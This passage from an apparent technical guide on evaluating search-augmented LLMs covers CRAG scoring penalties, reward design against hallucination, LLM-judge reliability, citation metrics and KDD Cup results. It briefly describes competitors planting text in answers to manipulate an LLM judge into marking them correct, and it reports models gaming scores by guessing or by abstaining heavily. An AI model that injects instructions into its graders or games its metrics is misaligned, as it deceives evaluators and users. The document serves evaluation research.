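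Without search, GPT-4 Turbo answered 33.5% of questions correctly and 13.5% incorrectly. With 50 web pages per question and the knowledge graph, it answered 43.6% correctly and 30.1% incorrectly. Its truthfulness score on CRAG fell from 20.0 to 13.4 because wrong answers increased more than correct ones.

Search increased right answers by 10.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 16.6, while abstentions fell by 26.7 points. Only about 38% of the net increase in answers came from right ones, which is below the 50% at which answering starts to score better than abstaining.

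With a smaller penalty, search would have come out ahead. The two scores are equal when

33.5 − 13.5λ = 43.6 − 30.1λ

which gives a λ of about 0.61. A team that considers a wrong answer half as bad as a right answer is good should prefer the version with search, and a team that uses CRAG's penalty should prefer the version without it.

These results are now history. Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CRAG-MM's questions about photographs in 2025, with newer models. The table below gives the change in right and wrong answers, in percentage points, when each model received search results:

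| Model and sources | Right answers | Wrong answers | Search raises the score if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CRAG, 2024* | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 5 pages | +2.4 | +14.7 | below 0.16 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 5 pages and graph | +7.8 | +11.6 | below 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 50 pages and graph | +10.1 | +16.6 | below 0.61 |
| Llama 3 70B, 50 pages and graph | +8.3 | +2.7 | below 3.1 |
| *CRAG-MM, 2025* | | | |
| GPT-5 Mini, image and web search | +11.3 | −1.8 | any value |
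| Gemini 2.5 Flash, image and web search | +13.3 | +2.1 | below 6.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, image and web search | −0.2 | +28.2 | never |

GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 18.4 to 31.5, and no choice of penalty would reverse that result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4 Turbo had. When it received search results, its abstentions fell from 28.9% to 0.9%, but almost all the extra answers were wrong, so its score fell from −9.3 to −37.7. Even in 2025, then, whether search made a model more truthful depended heavily on the model. Newer models have since overtaken all three and may behave differently.

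### How accuracy rewards guessing

Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep making things up. Since only a guess can earn a point when a model doesn't know the answer, its best strategy is never to abstain. They note that search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing can still earn a point when the search fails to find an answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for an abstention.

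OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but under CRAG's formula it scores −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

The argument matters most if developers train models to do well on such scores. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such training in *TruthRL*. Their method has a model write several replies to the same question, gives each one a reward, and makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. In one version, a right answer earned 1 and anything else earned −1. If the model wrote one false answer and one "I don't know", both earned −1, so the training favored neither over the other. In the other version, an abstention earned 0, as in CRAG, so the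 training favored it over the false answer.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG questions with search results, then tested it on CRAG:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 5.3 |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 20.8 |
| CRAG's three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 |

The model trained only to give correct answers almost stopped abstaining. The three-way reward reduced correct answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. That is a good trade unless the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a fifth of the value of a correct one. This is fairly direct evidence, though from small models, that the scoring rule changes how often a model hallucinates.

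Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding each abstention with half a point. The truthfulness score fell to 34.7, and they concluded that a reward of 0 was best. But the truthfulness score also gives an abstention 0 points, so it favours a model trained that way. The model trained with the half-point reward got 50.5% right and only 15.8% wrong. It would have outscored the model trained with a reward of 0 if the score had deducted more than about 1.7 points for each wrong answer.

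*TIAR* (2026), a paper on a related training method, objects that the three-way reward fixes the threshold at one half however hard the question is. Its method bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model's own attempts at that question succeed: 1 if all of them fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This strengthens the incentive to choose the better of answering and abstaining but doesn't move the threshold, since abstaining still earns a higher expected reward only when fewer than half the attempts succeed. A fixed threshold isn't obviously a fault in a benchmark, because harder questions already lower the chance of being right, and a false answer to a hard question isn't necessarily more harmful than one to an easy question.

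### Who should set the penalty

CRAG's penalty of 1 is easy to understand, but Yang and colleagues justify it only on the general ground that false answers damage users' trust more than missing ones. That supports having a penalty but doesn't show how large it should be. CRAG also penalises a wrong film cast and a wrong share price equally, though the first is a nuisance and the second could lose someone money.

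Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call the resulting 50% threshold "not uniformly appropriate", though arguably better than ordinary accuracy, in a later version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm varies between questions, products and groups of users, as they pointed out in 2025. They propose stating the penalty in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses three points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as two, but its formula, *t*/(1 − *t*) for a threshold *t*, gives three.) Some human exams work this way, including India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT.

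The 2026 paper tests the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues first added a simple check against hallucination, in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its right answers minus its wrong ones rose from 5 to 28. The other three models' results changed in the same directions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the check, even though it made all four models more reliable.

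The models were then told how they would be scored. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 5 to 18, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. So the models adjusted to the penalty, but not enough. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Stating the penalty would make CRAG fairer too, because a model would no longer have to guess what "uncertain" means. But it would make the test less realistic. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, and a good assistant should recognize without being told that a question about medicine needs more care than one about films.

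Whatever the penalty for wrong answers, three labels also can't distinguish a release date that is one day off from one that is ten years off, or a flat assertion from "I think it was 2019, but please check". Kalai and colleagues accept this and call the three categories a "false trichotomy", but still consider them better than just right and wrong. CRAG's "acceptable" label helps with small errors, but only when humans grade the answers.

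The person responsible for the product is probably best placed to choose λ, since they know who the users are and how harmful a mistake would be. They should choose it before seeing any results, or they may be tempted to pick the value that most favors their own system. Benchmark builders can't know how harmful mistakes would be in every product, but they can publish the shares of right, wrong and missing answers, as Yang and colleagues do, so that anyone can calculate a score with a different penalty.

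### Comparing an answer with the reference

CRAG grades answers automatically in two steps. First, a program marks an answer correct if it exactly matches a reference answer. If it doesn't match, an LLM judge decides whether it is correct, wrong or missing.

The second step is necessary because models word their answers freely. In a sample prompt that Yang and colleagues published, the reference answer is "195 seconds" and the model writes "3 minutes 15 seconds is 195 seconds", which the judge should accept. In another example, the question is who wrote a 2002 edition of *The Taming of the Shrew*. The reference answers are William Shakespeare and Roma Gill, and the model replies "Roma Shakespeare". The judge should reject this reply even though both words appear in the reference answers.

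The published prompt is similar but not identical to the one used in CRAG's competition. Yang and colleagues withheld the exact wording to prevent prompt attacks, in which a system's answer contains text meant to manipulate the judge. For instance, a competitor who knew the required output format could add a line telling the judge to mark the answer as true. Without the exact prompt, however, outsiders can't reproduce the competition's automatic grading exactly.

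Language models tend to favour their own writing, so Yang and colleagues averaged the results of two judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B was also one of the models they tested, and averaging would only halve any advantage it gave its own answers.

Both judges, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, recognised every abstention. In separating right answers from wrong ones, Llama 3 agreed with the human graders 98.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 94.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was too strict, since the human graders had accepted about 13% of the answers it marked wrong. Each of these mistakes subtracts a point where one should have been added.

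A judge with high overall accuracy can still often be mistaken when it marks an answer wrong. Wang and colleagues report that CRAG-MM's judge, GPT-4o, was 99.1% accurate, but people had accepted nearly a third of the answers it marked wrong. Both figures can be true if the sample contained few wrong answers. The published error rates imply that people had marked only about 11% of the sample right and 2.5% wrong. The remaining 86% or so must have been abstentions, which are easy to recognise.

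Most systems answer far more often than that, which gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. The judge marked 9.2% of right answers as wrong and 8.3% of wrong answers as right. If its error rates were the same for GPT-5 Mini with image and web search, the model's true score would be about 39 instead of 31.5. That is only an estimate, but the difference is larger than many gaps between systems that such benchmarks report.

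Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. Wei and colleagues had three models grade the same CRAG answers, and the score of their best system ranged from 35.6 to 39.7. That system came first each time, but two weaker systems swapped places. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the untrained model scored 5.3 and a version trained on reference answers scored 1.4. With Gemma 3 27B, they scored 6.5 and 6.7. Small differences between systems are therefore not meaningful if different judges graded them, and may not be meaningful even if the same judge graded both.

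A judge of this kind cannot correct a wrong reference answer. CRAG-MM prompts GPT-4o to treat the reference as always correct. CRAG's human graders had to check each answer with a search engine, so they could accept a correct answer even when the reference was wrong.

### Conversations that end after two failures

CRAG-MM also includes conversations of two to six turns. Wang and colleagues end a conversation after two wrong or missing answers in a row and count all the remaining turns as missing, to imitate how real users tend to give up on an assistant that keeps failing. They average the points within each conversation, then across conversations.

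Suppose a system would answer five questions right, wrong, "I don't know", right and right. Without the rule, it would score 1 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 points, an average of 0.4. With the rule, the conversation ends after the third turn, so the system never gives the last two answers and its average is 0.

The stopping rule affects when guessing raises the expected score. If a system has just failed one turn, abstaining on the next ends the conversation, and it scores nothing more. Suppose it could expect a net gain of one point from the turns after that. A correct guess would then be worth two points on average, one for the current turn and one from later turns, while a wrong guess would lose a point. If *p* is the probability of guessing correctly, the expected gain from guessing is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, which is positive whenever *p* is above one third. A scoring system designed to discourage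 guessing can therefore encourage it after a first failure. A very unreliable system benefits from stopping, because each skipped turn scores 0 when it would probably have scored −1.

Skipped turns also make the other figures harder to interpret. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 13.4% of turns wrong, but 88.1% of its conversations ended early. Its 57.5% missing answers include both abstentions and questions it never received, and the published rates don't separate the two. When Llama 3.2 90B received search results, its truthfulness score rose from 12.7 to 18.9, but the share of its conversations that ended early, representing users who gave up, also rose from 64.7% to 81.7%.

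## Finding the cause of a wrong answer

A count of wrong answers gives a developer little idea of what to repair. The retriever may have missed the right page, the agent may have stopped searching too soon, or the model may have misread a page it had. With a frozen collection, testers can separate these causes by running the same questions several times and changing one part of the system between runs.

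### Four runs of the same questions

A useful sequence starts with the model alone and ends with perfect search results:

1. The model answers from memory, without search.
2. It searches with a weak retriever, such as BM25.
3. It searches the same documents with a strong retriever.
4. It receives all the evidence documents and doesn't search.

On BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues tested ten models without search, with BM25 and with a strong embedding retriever, Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Accuracy was as follows:

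| Model | No search | BM25 | Embedding retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.18% | 55.90% | 70.12% |
| o3 | 19.52% | 49.28% | 63.49% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.13% | 28.67% | 42.89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.69% | 14.34% | 36.75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.42% | 15.54% | 36.14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.86% | 14.58% | 35.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.13% | 15.54% | 33.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.47% | 19.04% | 28.67% |
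| Qwen3-32B | 0.96% | 3.49% | 10.36% |
| Search-R1 | 0.48% | 3.86% | 10.36% |

Only GPT-4.1 was given all the evidence, and it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. The models are from 2025, so the differences between the columns are now more useful than the scores.

The no-search column measures what a model can answer from memory. GPT-5 and o3 can answer a lot of the questions this way, possibly because they had trained on BrowseComp. GPT-5 scored 26% without search and 70% with it, so it must have answered at least 44% of the questions correctly with search that it had missed without it. Fewer than 26 of its 70 points may have come from memory, because search may have led it to change some answers it would otherwise have got right.

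The agent and the documents are the same in the BM25 and embedding columns, so the difference in scores comes from the ranking. Switching from BM25 to embedding retrieval raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and GPT-4.1's by 21. An agent that gets better results will also write different queries afterwards, so the gain includes the effect of those queries as well as the better pages. The comparison can't show how much a still better retriever would add.

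For GPT-4.1, supplying the evidence made the largest difference. It answered 294 of the 830 questions correctly with the embedding retriever and 776 with all the evidence. Most of its mistakes therefore began before it had the right documents. But this run changes several things at once. The evidence is complete, there are no hard negatives, and the model no longer has to decide what to look for or when to stop. The model presumably also sees whole documents, although the modest benefit of the full-document tool suggests that this explains only a small part of the gain. Another run that mixed the hard negatives with the evidence would show how much of the remaining gain comes from removing distractions.

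Chen and colleagues did not publish a score for GPT-5 with all the evidence supplied. If GPT-5 read the evidence only as well as GPT-4.1, searching would account for about 23 of the 30 points it missed and reading for the rest. GPT-5 is the stronger model, so reading probably accounts for a smaller share than that.

These accuracy figures also can't show whether a better retriever reduced hallucination, because the extra correct answers might all have been abstentions before.

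### Queries, searches and confidence

Chen and colleagues also tested the retrievers without an agent, using each whole question as the query. The top 100 results from BM25 contained just 4.7% of the evidence documents. When GPT-5 used BM25, it sent about 23 queries per question and got five results for each. These roughly 116 results contained 61.70% of the evidence. With the embedding retriever, the share of evidence found rose from 47.7% without the agent to 78.98% with it. The number of results was similar in each comparison, so most of the improvement must have come from GPT-5's queries.

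Qwen3-32B had the opposite problem. It searched less than once per question on average, despite an instruction in its prompt to use the search tool. With the embedding retriever, it found 7.80% of the evidence, whereas using the whole question as the query and reading the top five results would have found 14.5%. For this model, a developer should get it to search more before paying for a better index.

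More searching can also make up for a weak retriever. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, using BM25, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the embedding retriever, both answered 28.67% of the questions correctly and found about 35% of the evidence. But gpt-oss-120B needed 19 searches per question, while Gemini needed six. You could not tell from accuracy alone that the two systems need different fixes.

A better retriever usually saved searches too. GPT-5's average fell from 23.23 to 21.74 and GPT-4.1's from 10.35 to 8.67.

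The agents also had to give a confidence percentage for each answer. Calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and how often the answers are right. If an agent assigns 90% confidence to a group of answers and only 35% of them are correct, its error on that group is 55 points.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Embedding retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.57% | 13.50% | 9.11% |
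| o3 | 14.07% | 12.58% | 16.77% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11.95% | 22.00% | 12.79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.83% | 68.96% | 54.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.72% | 51.58% | 44.08% |

With the embedding retriever, GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 were both about 36% accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was four times Opus 4's, so its users would have received many more confident wrong answers. Better search doesn't always improve calibration. o3 became more accurate with the embedding retriever, but its calibration got worse.

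The public BrowseComp-Plus leaderboard ranks agents and retrievers separately. The first ranking compares agents by their answers, and readers can filter it by retriever. The filter matters because changing the retriever changed Sonnet 4's score by 22 points, while Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120B differed by only six points when they used the same retriever. The second ranking scores retrievers against the human labels for evidence and gold documents.

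### Tracing one answer

Averages can help a team decide where to start, but they don't explain a particular mistake. Suppose an agent names the wrong publication when answering BrowseComp-Plus's question about the bread-making paper. Because the collection is frozen, a tester can look up what each search returned and send the same queries to another retriever without running the agent again.

| What the tester finds | Likely cause |
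|---|---|
| The paper never appeared, but another retriever finds it with the same queries | Ranking |
| No retriever finds it with those queries | The agent's queries |
| The paper appeared, but the passage needed was beyond the first 512 tokens | The search interface |
| The passage was visible, and the model answers correctly when given only the evidence | Misleading pages or a missing clue |
| The model is still wrong when given only the evidence | Misreading, or a mistake in the reference answer |

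A model can give a different answer even when nothing has changed, so one successful rerun is weak evidence. The tester should repeat each condition a few times.

### When the pages lack the answer

This procedure needs evidence labels, which most collections don't have. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, offers a substitute. It defines retrieved text as sufficient if the text contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't suffice to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

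The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, which lets a rater judge the text without a reference answer. The two mistaken reports about the cast of *Gold Mountain* would count as sufficient, since they agree on a definite answer. Joren and colleagues tested raters on 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 93% of them correctly, and checking whether the text contained the reference answer gave the correct label for 81%.

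They then applied the rater to three question sets to compare how several 2024 models responded with sufficient and insufficient text. On Musique, a set of multi-hop questions, the supplied text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. The models often answered such questions wrongly when they should have abstained. Better retrieval alone would not have removed the hallucinations, because the models also made mistakes when the text was sufficient, usually by giving a false answer rather than abstaining.

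Supplying text also made the models less willing to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without text | Abstained with text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of that fall is desirable, because the text answers many of the questions. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of text may also make a model more confident, which would explain why it answers even when the text is insufficient.

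A correct answer also doesn't prove that the search worked, because the models answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases where the text was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases the text contained part of the answer and the model filled in the rest from memory. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model that answered correctly must have drawn the role from memory.

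Abstaining whenever the rater rates the text insufficient would therefore discard all of those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined this rating with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were hallucinations, and withheld the riskiest ones. Among the questions a model still answered, the share it got right rose by 2–10%. They also trained models on examples where "I don't know" was the right reply, but these models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

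### Checking claims against their pages

Sufficient text is no guarantee that the model used it. To find out whether the pages support an answer, a checker splits the answer into claims, finds the page cited for each one and compares the two. Suppose a system writes four things about *Gemini Man*:

| Claim | Cited page | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It came out in October 2019 | A filmography with that date | Supported | 1 |
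| It stars Will Smith and Benedict Wong | A review that names only Smith | Partly supported | 0.5 |
| Clive Owen is in the cast | A page about the 1976 television series | Unsupported | 0 |
| Mary Elizabeth Winstead is in the cast | None | Unsupported | 0 |

All four claims are true, but the answer scores 50% on citation precision and 37.5% on citation recall. Precision is the average number of points per citation (1.5 ÷ 3), and recall is the average number of points per claim (1.5 ÷ 4). Useless citations lower precision, and claims without citations lower recall.

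The size of a claim affects the score. If the checker splits the claim about Smith and Wong in two, the claim about Smith scores one point and the claim about Wong scores zero. Recall becomes 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, although the answer hasn't changed.

The points and averages in this example follow the RAG track of TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual series of search evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. The track scores answers sentence by sentence. In the 2025 edition, systems answered long questions in up to 400 words and cited passages from MS MARCO V2.1, the collection that RAVine also uses. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report that NIST's assessors checked only the first passage cited for each sentence, as they had the year before. This let them cover more questions for the same money,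 but a sentence gets no credit if its second citation supports it and its first doesn't.

In DeepResearchGym, Ning and colleagues use a language model to extract a report's factual claims and the web addresses cited for them. They then fetch each cited page and have a language model choose one of the same three labels. Precision is the average support among claims with citations. Recall is the share of claims that have any citation, whether or not it supports them. The *Gemini Man* answer would score 75% on this version of recall and 37.5% on TREC's.

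The difference has a large effect on real systems. Perplexity's deep research model cited sources for 99.22% of its claims, but its precision was only 55.65%. The open-source GPT-Researcher cited sources for 94.29% of its claims, with a precision of 89.11%. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough equivalent of TREC's recall, about 55% for Perplexity and 84% for GPT-Researcher. Unsupported claims may not account for all of Perplexity's low precision. Ning and colleagues read reports from the commercial systems and found that citations sometimes covered a whole section rather than one claim, and that some cited pages could not be fully crawled.

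RAVine, by Xu and colleagues, instead splits a report into blocks wherever a citation appears, because one factual statement can run over several sentences and some sentences need no citation. Before the test, a language model extracts "nuggets", facts that a good answer should include, from passages that people had marked as relevant. Each nugget stays linked to the pages it came from, and nuggets that mean the same thing are merged along with their links. A judge then only has to decide which nuggets each block contains, and the links determine which pages the block should have cited.

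Suppose a block mentions Wong's role and cites a cast list and a review, but the collection's nuggets link that role to the cast list and a studio page. The block cites one of the two expected pages, so its recall is 50%. One of its two citations was expected, so its precision is also 50%. This method avoids a separate round of support checks, but it counts a correct citation as a mistake if the review also mentions the role and nobody linked it to the nugget.

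Four benchmarks thus use "recall" for four different quantities:

| Benchmark | What citation or support recall measures |
|---|---|
| TREC RAG track | Average support across all sentences |
| DeepResearchGym | Share of claims with any citation |
| RAVine | Share of the expected pages that a block cites |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Share of the labelled evidence documents that the agent cites |

### How well LLM judges agree with people

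Checking claims by hand is slow, so most teams use an LLM judge. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST's assessors on the same pairs of sentences and passages from 45 submissions. On the 6,742 pairs that the assessors labelled from scratch, the two gave the same label 56% of the time. Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have matched about 34% of the time, so the agreement was above chance but modest.

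Most of the difference came from how strict the judges were. The assessors labelled 35% of the pairs as unsupported, while GPT-4o labelled only 18% that way and often gave "partial support" instead. On another 4,165 pairs, the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The higher agreement does not necessarily mean that the labels were better, because the assessors may simply have accepted GPT-4o's label.

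Thakur and colleagues then gave 537 of the disagreements to an independent person who had not seen either label. Where the assessors had worked from scratch, that person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs and with the original assessor on 31%. The human labels evidently contain errors too. Some assessors overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One assessor labelled as unsupported a sentence saying that two people were both 19, although the passage gave both ages as 19. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating security specialists as police. Because the check used only one extra person and only pairs on which the first two judges had disagreed, it can't give an overall error rate for either.

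The 2025 track repeated the comparison with a newer judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Upadhyay and colleagues found that it ranked the submissions in much the same order as people did, and they consider it a reliable substitute for comparing whole systems. But it scored every submission that both had graded higher than people did. One submission got 48% from human assessors and 79% from the model, which placed it 6th instead of 17th. These support scores covered only 17 questions, so small differences in rank mean little. A team can reasonably use such a judge to choose between two versions of its system, but should not publish the judge's score as the share of claims that the sources support.

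Ning and colleagues report much higher agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for citation precision (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, their seven annotators, all co-authors, chose the better of two reports rather than labelling claims. The result shows that citation scores agree with people's overall preferences, but it is weak evidence that the judge labels a given claim correctly.

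### Right answers with missing support

On BrowseComp-Plus, agents have to explain their answers and cite documents, so Chen and colleagues could measure citations alongside accuracy. With the embedding retriever, the results for five models were:

| Model | Accuracy | Evidence found | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.12% | 78.98% | 61.05% |
| o3 | 63.49% | 73.24% | 43.83% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 42.89% | 52.63% | 29.33% |
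| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.75% | 47.33% | 36.22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.14% | 50.84% | 36.67% |

Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B found about the same share of the evidence. gpt-oss-120B answered more questions correctly, but Opus 4 cited 72% of the evidence it found, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-120B.

An agent can answer correctly without citing all the evidence. Asked about the bread-making paper, it might cite the paper itself but leave out the authors' two web pages, which confirm the clues about West Bengal and the PhD. If those three documents were all the evidence, its citation recall would be 33%. It could also have guessed the answer from part of the evidence or remembered it. Xu and colleagues found in RAVine that models tend to draw on their own knowledge when writing the final report, which leaves readers with no source to check.

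Citation recall doesn't establish whether an explanation contains unsupported claims, because it measures which documents an agent cites, not what the agent says they contain. Recall can be low even when every claim is supported, since the agent might cite only one of two pages that confirm the same clue, or a useful page that nobody labelled. Finding unsupported claims requires comparing each claim with the page cited for it.

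The TREC results show that support can also come at the expense of completeness. Assessors measured how many of the vital facts each answer fully covered, as well as how well the cited passages supported its sentences. Four of the submissions scored as follows:

| Submission | Vital facts covered | Support, judged by people | Support, judged by gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 6% | 84% | 95% |
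| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 19% | 79% | 87% |
| auto_plan | 29% | 45% | 68% |
| Kun-Third | 39% | 36% | 50% |

Of the 20 submissions that assessors checked by hand, the one with the best support covered the fewest vital facts, and the one that covered the most had fairly poor support. One submission did badly at both, scoring about 9% on each. A developer who optimised only for support could end up with a system that copies safe sentences and leaves out most of the answer.

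### Errors along the way

A mistake made ten steps earlier may not show in the final answer or its citations. For Deep Research Bench, Bosse and colleagues therefore examined traces, the step-by-step logs of an agent's reasoning, actions and tool results. After reading many by hand, they listed 15 kinds of failure and had o3 check one step for one kind of failure at a time. They had earlier asked a model to list any problems in a whole trace, but it raised many false alarms and missed most of the real failures.

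They trusted the automatic labels for only three kinds of failure. An agent could invent information in a search query or other tool call, repeat a call it had already made, or forget something it had already found. The rates per step for six agents were:

| Agent's model | Invented information | Repeated a call | Forgot information | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.9% | 4.4% | 11.5% | 4.1 |
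| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 16.2% | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.9% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 1.4% | 23.6% | 11.1% | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 1.4% | 17.5% | 17.1% | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 1.1% | 19.8% | 9.0% | 10.5 |

Bosse and colleagues count invented information in a tool call as a hallucination, but it differs from a false statement in the answer. An agent that searches for a nonexistent document may find nothing and recover, or it may keep going. For example, o3 repeatedly searched for a made-up identifier of a government document that it treated as the source of the number it needed. The rates in the table work out to about two such hallucinations every three runs for DeepSeek-R1 and one every six or seven runs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

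Forgetting information was the best predictor of a low task score (p = 0.014). Inventing information came second, with weaker evidence (p = 0.055), and repeated calls had no clear effect. Together, the three explained only about 13% of the variation in scores on data held back for testing, so failures mostly had other causes. One was accepting a bad answer too readily, which Bosse and colleagues blame for perhaps 5–10% of failures in the best models. In one task that asked for the highest-quality figure available, o3 immediately accepted a poor one, although the better source was its second search result.

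The sample was small, with 16 to 32 traces per agent, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. The analysis also can't show that forgetting caused the low scores, because a hard task could make an agent both forget more and score worse. Bosse and colleagues suggest testing this by correcting the faulty step in a trace, restarting the agent from that point and measuring how much the answer improves, but they did not run that experiment.

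## Comparing teams in a shared competition

Researchers who publish a new system have little reason to tune the baseline they compare it with. A competition reduces the resulting bias, because every team tries to win with the same questions, pages and hardware. Meta used CRAG for the 2024 KDD Cup and CRAG-MM for the 2025 KDD Cup.

### Rules and hardware

AIcrowd's page for the 2024 competition and Meta's official rules for 2025 describe similar conditions:

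| | 2024 (CRAG) | 2025 (CRAG-MM) |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Five web pages per question | Photograph and image search |
| Task 2 | Five pages and the mock APIs | Image search and web search |
| Task 3 | 50 pages and the mock APIs | Conversations of two to six turns, with both searches |
| Main model | Llama 2 or Llama 3, up to 70 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, with 11 or 90 billion parameters |
| Other models | Under 1.5 billion parameters | Under 1.6 billion parameters |
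| Hardware | Four NVIDIA T4 chips with 16 GB each | One NVIDIA L40S chip with 48 GB |
| Time limit | 10 seconds per question, temporarily 30 | 10 seconds per turn |

One paragraph of the 2025 rules also allows Pixtral 12B, a Mistral model, but another excludes every base model except Llama.

Teams submitted their code and model weights, and the organisers ran them with the internet disconnected, so no team could search the live web or send a question to a stronger model during the test. Teams could still train their Llama models beforehand, and several used GPT-4o to prepare the training data.

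The hardware limited the choice of model more than the list in the rules did. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 90 billion parameters needs about 180 GB of memory, nearly four times what the 2025 machine had. Teams could compress the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, but it also had to answer within ten seconds. In the final phase, a single late answer disqualified the whole submission, according to Meta's *Urgent Action Required* (2025). Three of the leading teams used the 11-billion-parameter version.

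For both benchmarks, the organisers released 30% of the questions for development and 30% as a public test, and kept 40% private. In CRAG-MM, Wang and colleagues also reserved two subject areas for the private set, to check whether systems could handle subjects absent from the released questions.

An LLM judge chose the finalists, and people then graded their answers. In 2024, people graded 15 teams, according to Meta and AIcrowd's *Final Evaluation Process & Team Scores*, although the rules had specified ten. The organisers also checked the winners' code for text meant to manipulate the judge and for too many hard-coded answers.

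The 2025 organisers changed the test during the competition. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 Now Open* (2025) announced that they had removed ambiguous questions, added new ones and replaced the embedding model behind the web search. They also reduced the resolution of the photographs from smart glasses. The changes were probably improvements, but scores from before and after them are not comparable.

The final truthfulness scores, after human grading, were:

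| Year and task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, task 1 | db3, 28.4 | md_dh, 24.0 | ElectricSheep, 21.8 |
| 2024, task 2 | db3, 42.7 | APEX, 41.0 | md_dh, 31.0 |
| 2024, task 3 | db3, 47.8 | APEX, 44.9 | vslyu-team, 25.6 |
| 2025, task 1 | Dianping-Trust-Safety, 12.8 | db3, 8.4 | CRUISE, 6.7 |
| 2025, task 2 | Team_NVIDIA, 23.3 | db3, 22.1 | AcroYAMALEX, 21.4 |
| 2025, task 3 | db3, 36.8 | BlackPearl, 30.9 | Dianping-Trust-Safety, 29.7 |

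### Teams that hardly answered

During the 2025 competition, the organisers noticed that many of the top systems were abstaining on close to 90% of questions. In Meta's *Important Update on Missing/Refusal Rate*, they called this "clearly unintended even if encouraged by the evaluation metric". They said they might disqualify teams that abstained too often, but refused to give a limit because teams would then tune their systems to it.

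Competitors objected that the automatic leaderboard still rewarded abstention and that only its top teams would reach the human graders. One wrote that a team could not get into the top ten without abstaining heavily. Leaderboard figures published by the team BlackPearl support this claim for task 1, where the fifth-placed team abstained on 94.0% of the questions, answered 4.4% correctly and got 1.5% wrong.

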